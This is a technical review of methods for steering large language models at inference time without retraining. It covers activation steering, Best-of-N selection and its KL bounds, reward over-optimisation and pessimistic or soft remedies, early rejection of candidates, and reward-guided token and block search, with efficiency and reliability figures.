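# Efficiency and reliability problems in guiding large language models without retraining

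## Guiding a language model without retraining it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers usually change its behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in earlier training. Other methods steer the output of a model (the "guided model") while it runs, without changing its weights. They rewrite the input, edit the numbers the network computes, correct its predictions or choose among several outputs. Researchers call these methods inference-time, test-time or training-free alignment, where "inference" means running a trained model.

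An operator can therefore guide a model without paying for a training run, serve two customers with different requirements from one stored copy, and remove the guidance immediately. However, guidance usually adds computation to every answer, whereas training is done once. Guidance also works better on some inputs than on others.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A forward pass is one run of the network over its input. The input goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every token position. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 40 layers, and each of its activation vectors holds 5,120 numbers.

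After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the final activation h into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which yields probabilities:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W h + b)

W and b are fixed weights. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the middle logit by 1 makes the first two tokens equally likely, at about 0.47 each, and leaves about 0.06 for the third. The program then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

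A naive version of this loop would reprocess the entire text for every new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the standard way to avoid this. The model passes information between positions through an operation called attention. Each position produces a "key" and a "value", and how well a later position matches an earlier key determines how much of the earlier value it receives. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the program stores them in what is called the KV cache.

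Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decoding, it adds one token per forward pass and reads the full cache each time. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that prefill is mostly limited by arithmetic speed, and decoding by how fast the hardware can fetch weights and cached data from memory.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Its size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates this as 131,072 bytes for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same type needs about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026). Several answers to the same prompt can share the prompt's part of the cache,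 which reduces the memory needed to sample many candidates.

Processing several sequences at once also helps, because the chips read the weights only once per step for all of them. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, How To Scale Your Model estimates that a decoding step takes at least 5 milliseconds for one sequence and 12 milliseconds for eight, each with its own cache of 8,192 tokens, so generating eight times as much text takes about 2.4 times as long. However, memory use rises from 33 to 80 GiB, and the chips run out of memory somewhere above sixteen sequences.

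### Five places to intervene

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. These stages correspond to the process above as follows.

| Place | What changes | Access needed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, examples or retrieved text in the input | Text input | Pre-decoding |
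| Activations | Vectors at chosen layers and positions | Model internals | In-decoding |
| Logits | Scores for the next token | Token scores | In-decoding |
| Choice among candidates | Which partial or complete answers survive | Repeated sampling and a scorer | In- or post-decoding |
| Finished answer | The text itself, through filtering or rewriting | Text output | Post-decoding |

The added computation and memory use differ a good deal from row to row. A longer prompt adds work in prefill and occupies cache for the rest of the answer. Adding a fixed steering vector to the activations at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes 5,120 additions per token, compared with roughly 26 billion arithmetic operations for the forward pass. Correcting the logits with a guide model, a second language model that makes its own predictions, also requires a forward pass of that model for each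 token. Generating several candidates multiplies the decoding work, and a separate rewriting model must generate the answer a second time.

An edit to the activations also affects later tokens, because every layer after the edit computes its keys and values from the altered vector, and the cache stores them. If an operator turns steering off halfway through a conversation, the cached keys and values from earlier turns still reflect it unless the system recomputes them. An edit after the last layer, just before the logits, affects later tokens only by changing which token is chosen.

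The three stages are not sharply separated. Pan and colleagues place one version of Best-of-N (generating N complete answers and returning the highest-scoring one) under in-decoding search, and a sentence-by-sentence version under post-decoding. They also rate every in-decoding method as inapplicable to closed models. This is correct for edits to activations but too strict for a search over complete answers, which needs only the text.

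### The goal as a formula

Defining the goal of guidance requires a score for answers and a measure of how much the guided output differs from the unguided output.

The score usually comes from a reward model, a model trained to rate how good a finished answer y is for a prompt x. In the usual method, described by Xiao and Zhu, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the reward r so that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b equals 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% probability of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%. The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer produces a single number, so scoring an answer requires a forward pass. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and selecting too strongly for it can reduce true quality even as the score keeps rising,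 a failure known as reward over-optimisation.

The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a guided distribution q and the original distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

summed over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q puts weight on answers that p made rare. For text, the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show. Small shifts accumulate: 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens.

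The standard objective is to choose the q that maximises

average reward under q − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where β is the price of departing from the original model. The best q has a simple form:

p*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The tilted distribution p* is the model's own distribution reweighted towards answers with high reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes its probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of p* gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective.

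Take a prompt with three possible answers, of which the model strongly favours the worst.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the weights before division by Z are 0.60 × 1, 0.30 × 2.72 and 0.10 × 7.39, which sum to 2.15. Average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, at a KL divergence of 0.30. Halving β to 0.5 raises the average reward to 1.59 and the divergence to 1.06. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.30, so its objective score at β = 1 is −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the unguided model and 0.77 for the tilted distribution.

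Tilting only multiplies the probabilities the model already gives to answers. An answer with a reward of 2 and an original probability of one in a million would rise to about three in a million at β = 1. The model's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to the desired answers before guidance, therefore limits what moderate guidance can do. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) identifies the same limit for methods that sample, which depend on the base model's ability to generate good candidates.

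Nobody can compute p* directly for real text, because Z sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^45 answers of just ten tokens. Practical methods therefore approximate p*. Best-of-N scores a handful of complete answers. Methods that act on each token need a value function, which estimates from a partial answer how good its completions will be. Adding vectors to the activations can produce only some distributions, and Entesari and colleagues point out that the tilted distribution is generally not one of them, even when the vector can differ at every position. Many steering vectors also come from example texts, without an explicit reward. For those, the formula is an ideal to compare the method against and does not describe what it computes.

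### What "training-free" covers

Guiding a language model without retraining it can still involve training other models. Pan and colleagues describe alignment "without heavily retraining LLMs", and the methods discussed above do keep the guided model frozen. But their survey also includes Aligner, a separate model trained to turn first drafts into more helpful and harmless answers, and methods that rely on trained reward models or small aligned language models. *SDA* (2025) similarly divides the field into auxiliary components that guide the output from outside and techniques that use the model's own abilities, such as having it revise its answer.

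*IDEEA* (2026) uses "training-free" more narrowly, for steering methods that compute their direction directly from a small set of contrasting activations, with no optimisation stage. The method of Entesari and colleagues does not qualify, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged, because it optimises while the model is in use. For each prompt, it repeatedly generates a batch of answers, scores them and adjusts the steering vectors by gradient ascent.

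A method that doesn't retrain the guided model may still require a lot of training elsewhere. A trained reward model may be reused across many guided models and purposes, so that each use accounts for little of the training compute. But if an operator must train a new classifier for each behaviour, much of the saving over fine-tuning may disappear. The guided model has usually had alignment training too, since it must be capable enough to respond to the guidance, a condition Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

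### Efficiency and reliability

Efficiency covers extra forward passes, delay, memory and tuning effort. Xiao and Zhu divide delay into the time to the first token, the time between later tokens and the time to the complete response. A long prompt mainly increases the time to the first token, while a guide model slows every token. If a filter must read the complete response, users see nothing until the model has finished generating it. Tuning effort is the work of finding a good layer, strength or set of examples. This work happens before deployment, so speed measurements don't include it.

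Guidance is reliable if it works on each input and not only on average, still works when the prompt changes, and leaves other behaviour intact. Averages can mislead badly. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of prompting and steering on two Llama models, scored behaviour from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete effect) and reported that the scores clustered at the two ends. The best average on the smaller model was 3.86. If every score were a 1 or a 5, that average would mean full success on about 72% of inputs and none on the other 28%.

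*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of activation steering in three ways, all at one steering strength chosen beforehand. It measures whether steering controls behaviour on ordinary inputs, preserves the model's general ability, and still works when prompts are altered. In one case, steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a hallucination task raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding a role description to the prompt lowered it to 0.67, even though the target behaviour and steering vector were unchanged.

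Pan and colleagues name three open challenges in their survey that fall under these two criteria. Some in-decoding methods damage general ability, because altered activations may no longer suit unrelated tasks. Nearly all methods add inference overhead. Training-free methods also generalise weakly to unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, which Pan and colleagues attribute to these methods' inability to learn from large alignment datasets. The survey is not quite consistent on this last point, since its comparison table rates every in-decoding method as generalising well. The results of Ding and colleagues give reason to doubt that rating, at least for the steering methods they tested.

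A conflict between flexibility and reliability remains. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that operators can continuously adjust the strength of activation steering, which they can't do with prompting. They tested 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma models and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together as strength increased. Ding and colleagues fix the strength in advance because operators are unlikely to recalibrate it for every new prompt format, so their test excludes the adjustability that makes steering attractive.

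If an operator changes the strength, the vector or the reward for each customer, evidence from one setting may not apply to the next. Testing a single setting and then keeping it fixed gives better grounds for trust, but it sacrifices some of the flexibility that these methods have over fine-tuning. Experiments are needed to show how far any method can be both flexible and reliable, and the answer may well differ between the five places of intervention.

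## Generating several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N is the simplest form of guidance with a reward model. The program draws N complete answers independently, scores each one and returns the best, so N is the only setting.

An operator can change N or swap the reward model between requests, but each answer a user sees requires N generations and N reward evaluations. Generation usually uses most of the compute, because scoring an answer takes only one forward pass.

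Memory is the next limit, because each candidate needs its own KV cache for the tokens it adds. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the caches for 64 answers of 1,000 tokens take 7.8 GiB. For a thousand such answers they take 122 GiB, more than an 80 GB chip can hold.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) say in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that increasing N, the number of candidates, adds little delay as long as the batch fits. They put practical values of N at 4 to 128, but add that matching the best post-training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000 candidates and dozens or hundreds of accelerators. A larger N can add more delay on busy servers. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that some candidates may have to queue, that a batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and that extra sequences can slow every decoding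 step.

### How far selection moves the output

Rank all possible answers by reward, and let u be the share of the model's output that scores lower than a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 candidates must all rank below it. Putting this density into the formula for KL divergence gives

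KL(Best-of-N ‖ original) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.20. For N = 64 it is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17. The returned answer's average rank under the reward model, N/(N + 1), rises from 89% to 98.5%, so eight times the compute improves it by less than ten percentage points.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The true divergence is lower when the same answer can turn up more than once. The three answers in the previous section have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, which raises the average reward from 0.50 to 1.21. The divergence is 0.52, against a bound of 0.64. The tilted distribution with the same divergence has an average reward of 1.26, so Best-of-4 loses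 very little reward in this case.

### Why rare good answers make N large

Coverage determines how large N must be. In the example, the best answer has a probability of 0.1, so it appears among N candidates with probability 1 − 0.9^N. This probability is 34% for four candidates and 90% for 22. If the model writes a good answer once in a thousand attempts, it must generate about 3,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of including one.

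*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that, on several kinds of problem with checkable answers, the share of problems that at least one sample solves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the number of samples again. The survey adds that a correct candidate is useful only if the selection step picks it. A proof checker or a set of software tests can pick correct candidates reliably, but a learned reward model makes mistakes.

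*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a guided model p covers a better target distribution π* by averaging the ratio π*(y)/p(y) over answers y drawn from the target. This average is called the coverage coefficient, and a high value means poor coverage. For example, if the target is the model's own output restricted to good answers, and 10% of the model's answers are good, the ratio is 10 for every good answer, so the coefficient is also 10.

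### When more candidates make the answer worse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer out of many is often one that the reward model has overrated, and the risk grows with the number of answers generated.

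Generating more answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest can improve quality at first, then sharply reduce it. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank under the reward model, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 10% of answers are worthless. One random answer has an average quality of 0.41. The average rises to 0.49 with Best-of-3, then falls to 0.34 with Best-of-8 and close to zero with Best-of-64, even though the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising.

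Huang and colleagues bound the loss, meaning the gap in average true reward between the target distribution and Best-of-N. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the bound is

loss ≲ C/N + √(N · ε²)

C is the coverage coefficient, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the guided model's ordinary answers. The first term falls as N grows because more candidates raise the chance of finding a good one. The second term grows because Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to N. An answer that the reward model badly overrates may be too rare to affect the average error much, but selection can still make it common. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01 (ε² = 0.0001), the terms are as follows.

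| N | C/N | √(N · ε²) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The first bound gives no information, because a loss cannot exceed 1 on this scale. The minimum is near N = 159, but that figure is only illustrative and can't be used to set N, because the constants are missing. In general, the best N grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), and an operator usually doesn't know C or ε, especially for an individual prompt.

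Huang and colleagues also prove that a tighter analysis could not remove this weakness. In some cases, the loss of Best-of-N grows with the square root of N. Even with the ideal N, its loss can shrink only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves √C · ε, or about 0.03 with the numbers above. Best-of-N matches that rate if the ratio π*(y)/p(y) is limited for every answer, not only on average.

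The experiments used GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, and drew subsamples of N answers from 20,000 per problem. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. At N = 8,192, the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-Mini was 5.6% below its unguided level. With ArmoRM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the same N raised accuracy by 13.1%. A large N is therefore not harmful in itself, and a better reward model, where one is available, may be the most direct remedy.

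### Pessimistic and soft selection

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is pessimism, which here means giving less weight to high scores that might be wrong. Their algorithm replaces the strict choice of the top candidate with a random one:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the weights w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the weight of the highest possible reward.
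4. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if the algorithm accepts none.

The weights grow linearly with the score, while those of the tilted distribution grow exponentially. At β = 1, an error that raises a score by 5 adds 5 to the linear weight but multiplies the exponential weight by 148. Linear weights also make rejection sampling practical. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, it takes on the order of 10 candidates, compared with about 22,000 for the tilted distribution.

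For a fixed β, the theory guarantees a minimum quality however large N becomes. On GSM8K with OASST and N = 8,192, the method scored 0.9% above the unguided Phi-3-Mini, while Best-of-N scored 5.6% below it. With ArmoRM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than Best-of-N. Many differences across the other tasks and reward models were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, since Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but did not tune N for Best-of-N. The ideal β depends on the coverage and the reward error, and in practice an operator has to find it by testing on answers of known quality.

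Soft Best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces, is easier to implement. It draws and scores N answers as usual, then picks answer i with probability

exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary Best-of-N, and for a very large β it becomes a random choice among the candidates. With many candidates, the output approaches the tilted distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining KL gap with N candidates is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, which is 0.09 at β = 0.5 and N = 16. Approximating strong guidance well still takes many candidates. At β = 0.1, about 55,000 are needed to guarantee a gap of 0.1 under the same bound.

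However, approaching the tilted distribution doesn't correct errors in the score, so soft Best-of-N helps against over-optimisation only if someone chooses β taking true quality into account.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues supply a way to make that choice. They prove that, for Best-of-N and some related methods, true quality either moves in one direction as guidance gets stronger or turns exactly once. Their algorithm HedgeTune searches for the turn:

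1. Collect a set of answers with both a reward-model score and a true score.
2. Convert the reward-model scores to ranks u between 0 and 1.
3. Write the expected true quality as a function of the setting. For Best-of-N it is the average of true quality weighted by N·u^(N−1).
4. Solve for the setting at which the slope is zero, and round it if the setting is N.

In the example with the worthless top 10%, the slope is zero at N = 2.6, so the algorithm returns 3.

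They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs Best-of-N with that many candidates. The only parameter to adjust is μ, and the method generates μ + 1 candidates on average. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward by at most 0.007. Real rewards are rarely uniform, so in practice the method closely approximates a tilt by rank, which can differ from a tilt by raw score.

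In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the reward model wrong only for the 5% it scored highest. Soft Best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards. They then trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. Tuning again avoided the decline in true reward whenever that reward first rose to a peak. When the small model's scores consistently conflicted with the larger one's, using no guidance worked best.

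HedgeTune needs true scores for its calibration set, which can come from people, a stronger judge or an expensive reward model. These scores only need to be collected once if the task stays the same. A single setting tuned on average quality may still be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The methods so far treat a high score with the same suspicion wherever it occurs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the pessimistic sampling of Huang and colleagues is too conservative for this reason, since it also holds back unusual answers that really are better. Their method, "caution", estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model:

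1. Before deployment, sample ordinary answers from the guided model.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's activations at one layer for those answers.
3. At run time, measure the network's squared prediction error on each candidate.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the candidate's reward, and return the highest result.

The small network predicts accurately only on text like its training data, so a large error means the reward may be unreliable. The extra computation per candidate is of the same order as that of a reward evaluation.

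Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K. They then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the OASST reward model. The table gives the best accuracy (in per cent) at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
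| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raises the peak and removes most of the decline, but a drop of 1.5 points remains, which does not fit well with the paper's description of the improvement as monotonic. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model completely worked better, so those results are as much evidence that the reward model was poor as that caution is a good fix.

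Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one case Yu and colleagues examine, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required format, and caution moved it to 996th place. They think the missing format is the likely reason. An excellent answer in an unusual form could also be ranked low.

Caution requires access to the reward model's internals and prompts from a similar task, but no quality labels. The operator also has to set the size of the penalty. On GSM8K, results were best when the penalty had 60 to 80% of the combined weight.

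### Whether Best-of-N needs repair

The case against Best-of-N depends partly on the performance measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace average true reward with the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the guided answer to a comparison answer. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a "true" reward may mean little. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change which answer Best-of-N picks, but it inflates the squared error in the bound from the 2025 analysis, which Block also worked on.

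Sriraman and Block prove that, under the win-rate measure, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still causes over-optimisation, so they propose simply choosing at random among the N/M highest-scoring candidates. With M = 8, this means picking one of the top 8 out of 64, or one of the top 80 out of 640, so the selection pressure stays roughly constant as N grows. M still needs tuning, and they expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the dominant method where a decline at large N is not a concern.

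The argument for using win rates is convincing for chat quality, where comparisons are the only data. It is weaker for rare but serious failures. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one equally as one loss, so an operator who worries about dangerous answers has reason to include the size of each loss in the calculation.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the guided model's sampling temperature, which controls how varied its answers are, and combines several reward models with calibrated weights. This method reduced over-optimisation on maths problems and on questions about images.

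### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on answers that it then discards. The program can stop generating an answer early if it is already clear that the answer won't be chosen. Sun and colleagues do this in a method called Speculative Rejection. It starts with more candidates than the chip's memory could hold if all of them were completed. Whenever memory is about to run out, it scores the partial answers, drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, and continues with the rest.

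In one example with 1,000 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Sun and colleagues scored every answer after 256 tokens. Dropping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. That cut-off isn't known in advance, so the figure is an ideal. In their full tests, Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one, with similar delay.

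Those tests compared the methods at equal reward, which does not necessarily mean equal quality. Speculative Rejection can begin with 5,000 candidates, and at that scale a weak reward model may seriously harm the quality of the chosen answer. Because faster search also lets a system over-optimise the reward with less compute, early stopping needs the same calibration as a large N.

The evidence that early text predicts the final ranking is fairly good for reasoning tasks. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) scores only the first reasoning step of 64 candidates and completes the best 16. This preserved the accuracy of all 64 with less than 30% of the original budget. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) finds that the first third of an answer gives a stable ranking. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) dispenses with the reward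 model: it compares the candidates with each other over a short stretch of early tokens, then finishes only the most promising one. (Branching out again from the surviving prefixes turns this into block or tree search, a subject for the next section.)

A trained check can work better than a general score. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, add a special token after each partial answer and train a small module to predict from the stored cache whether the answer will be correct. They generated 64 partial solutions of 2,048 tokens and completed only the eight rated most likely to be correct. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, this cut the number of tokens by 72%, and the eight solutions averaged 75.4% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for all 64. Using a separate judge model instead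 cut tokens by 54%, and average accuracy was 69.2%.

The module takes little compute to run but a lot to prepare, because its training labels come from sampling many continuations of each prefix, for instance 32. Bi and colleagues combine the finished answers by majority vote, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well a reward model would choose among the remaining answers. Their token savings should still carry over to Best-of-N.

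Generating fewer tokens does not always save time. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) attributes much of the delay in long reasoning tasks to the caches of many parallel answers, which fill the GPU's memory. Its method evaluates partial answers from their activations and reduces total delay by 45 to 70% on average compared with generating every answer and taking a vote. By contrast, *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that methods that set the number of samples during decoding can add substantial delay because they interrupt parallel work. It recommends predicting the right number before decoding begins.

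Another option is to let the first few candidates finish and then decide whether to draw more. Jacobson and colleagues do this in two batches. If the best answer so far has rank u, a second batch of N candidates should improve the rank by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With eight more candidates, the expected gain is 0.032 at u = 0.90 but only 0.0015 at u = 0.98. The program draws the second batch only if the expected gain outweighs the estimated resources and delay. It predicts the delay from the time the first batch took.

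In simulations over 24 combinations of models and prompts, Jacobson and colleagues measured the total generation and delay needed to match the reward of Best-of-40. Stopping between batches reduced this total by 10% when delay was not counted. When delay was counted, the reduction ranged from nearly zero, if all candidates could run in parallel at no extra delay, to 28%, if delay grew in proportion to the batch. The method therefore helps most on crowded servers, but they have not yet tested it on a live server.

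The highest-ranked candidate may also be unacceptable, since all N may be bad on a hard prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, therefore collect preference data in which people can also reject every option, and train a reward model to identify answers that are good enough. The program generates answers in small batches and stops once one passes the threshold. Tuning it for safety reduced the number of unacceptable answers that got through by 70%, while tuning it for speed made generation over 22% faster on average in a test on film-review sentiment. The two results used different thresholds, so an operator can't count on both gains together.

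## Scoring tokens and blocks during generation

A program can also use a reward model while the guided model is still writing, by scoring several possible next tokens or short passages, keeping a promising one and continuing from there. Later text builds on choices that scored well, so the search can reach answers that would rarely turn up among a few independent samples. But this requires running the reward model on unfinished text many times per answer.

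### One step of token-level search

ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", is an early method of this kind, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, set out its scoring rule. One step goes as follows:

1. The guided model runs one forward pass and produces the next-token logits.
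2. The program takes the k most probable tokens, for instance ten.
3. It appends each token separately to the text so far, and the reward model scores the ten resulting prefixes.
4. It adds the weighted reward to the log-probability of each token.
5. It picks the token with the highest total, or draws one from the softmax of the totals.

score(token) = log p(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far + token)

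The weight w corresponds to 1/β in the tilted distribution. Adding w·r to a log-probability multiplies the probability by exp(w·r), so each step is a small tilt over k tokens, and the normalising sum is easy to compute. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the reward model scores the prefixes ending in them 0, 1.5 and 0.5. With w = 1, the totals are 2, 2.5 and 0.5. The second token's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.57, and the first token's falls from 0.67 to 0.35.

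A suitable weight depends on the scale of the reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that too large a weight produces degenerate text, a form of reward over-optimisation. They bound the reward to limit how far the output can drift.

For an answer of 128 tokens with k = 10, ARGS needs 128 passes of the guided model and 1,280 reward evaluations, for a total of 1,408. Best-of-8 needs 1,024 passes and 8 evaluations, for a total of 1,032. The totals are similar, but ARGS can take much longer because it alternates between the two models 128 times, and neither can start until the other has finished. Best-of-8 generates its eight answers in parallel and scores them once at the end.

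### Searching in blocks

The program can score less often if it searches over blocks of text. In block-level beam search, it keeps W partial answers, called beams, and writes K continuations of each. It then scores all W × K candidates and keeps the best W. With two beams, four continuations and blocks of 16 tokens, an answer of 128 tokens takes 64 reward evaluations and 1,024 passes of the guided model, the same number of passes as Best-of-8.

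TreeBoN combines this idea with Best-of-N. It starts with several short openings, drops those that score poorly, and branches from the rest. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) treats it as beam search with a constant width.

Cascade reward sampling (CARDS) extends a single partial answer one segment at a time. It ends a segment where the guided model becomes uncertain about the next token, and the reward model scores the text up to that point. If the score falls below a threshold, CARDS usually discards the segment and has the model write another, up to a limited number of attempts.

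RAIN (rewindable auto-regressive inference) needs no separate reward model. The guided model evaluates its own unfinished text. If the evaluation is poor, the program returns to an earlier point and tries a different continuation. Rewinding takes little compute because the KV cache up to that point is still valid. However, the evaluations require extra forward passes, and their quality depends on how well the model can judge unfinished text.

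The choice of where to cut the text is surprisingly important. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) guided a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths problems, with five candidates per step. Without guidance, the model solved 68.5% of the problems.

| Where the program cuts | Scoring steps per answer | Accuracy |
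|---|---|---|
| Every 64 tokens | 9.3 | 73.0% |
| Every 128 tokens | 4.9 | 77.2% |
| At blank lines | 7.2 | 79.9% |

The most frequent scoring gave the smallest gain. Cuts at fixed intervals can fall in the middle of a sentence or equation, where a score carries little information, and each extra cut adds another chance of a bad choice.

Guiding generation toward one quality can also harm another. In a test on tutoring dialogues, guiding with an accuracy score raised accuracy from 64.0% to 71.3% but lowered student engagement from 33.8% to 26.6%. Shen and colleagues describe other qualities as staying close to their original levels, which doesn't quite match this drop.

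### Carrying the cache forward

Many search programs rebuild the text after every step and have the model read all of it again. Shen and colleagues compare this with a program that keeps the KV cache. For a prompt of |x| tokens, an answer of T tokens, N steps and K candidates per step, the work grows in proportion to

K(|x|N + NT) when the model re-reads the text

|x| + KT when the program carries the cache forward

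With a prompt of 100 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens, ten steps and five candidates, the formulas give 55,000 tokens without carrying the cache and 5,100 with it. The first figure is somewhat high because the answer is on average only half written when the model re-reads it. Carrying the cache removes the factor N, so adding steps no longer multiplies the number of tokens the model reads.

The program gives each candidate its own copy of the current cache, lets the model extend that copy, and then keeps only the winning candidate's copy. This also avoids piecing text together and converting it into tokens again, which may split the text differently around spaces or put special tokens in new places, changing the model's next-token probabilities.

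Carrying over the cache cut the delay of reward-guided search from 165.40 to 39.08 seconds on eight H100 GPUs, with 50 maths problems and five candidates per step. It also cut the delay of random sampling from 47.62 to 9.72 seconds, so guided search still took about four times as long.

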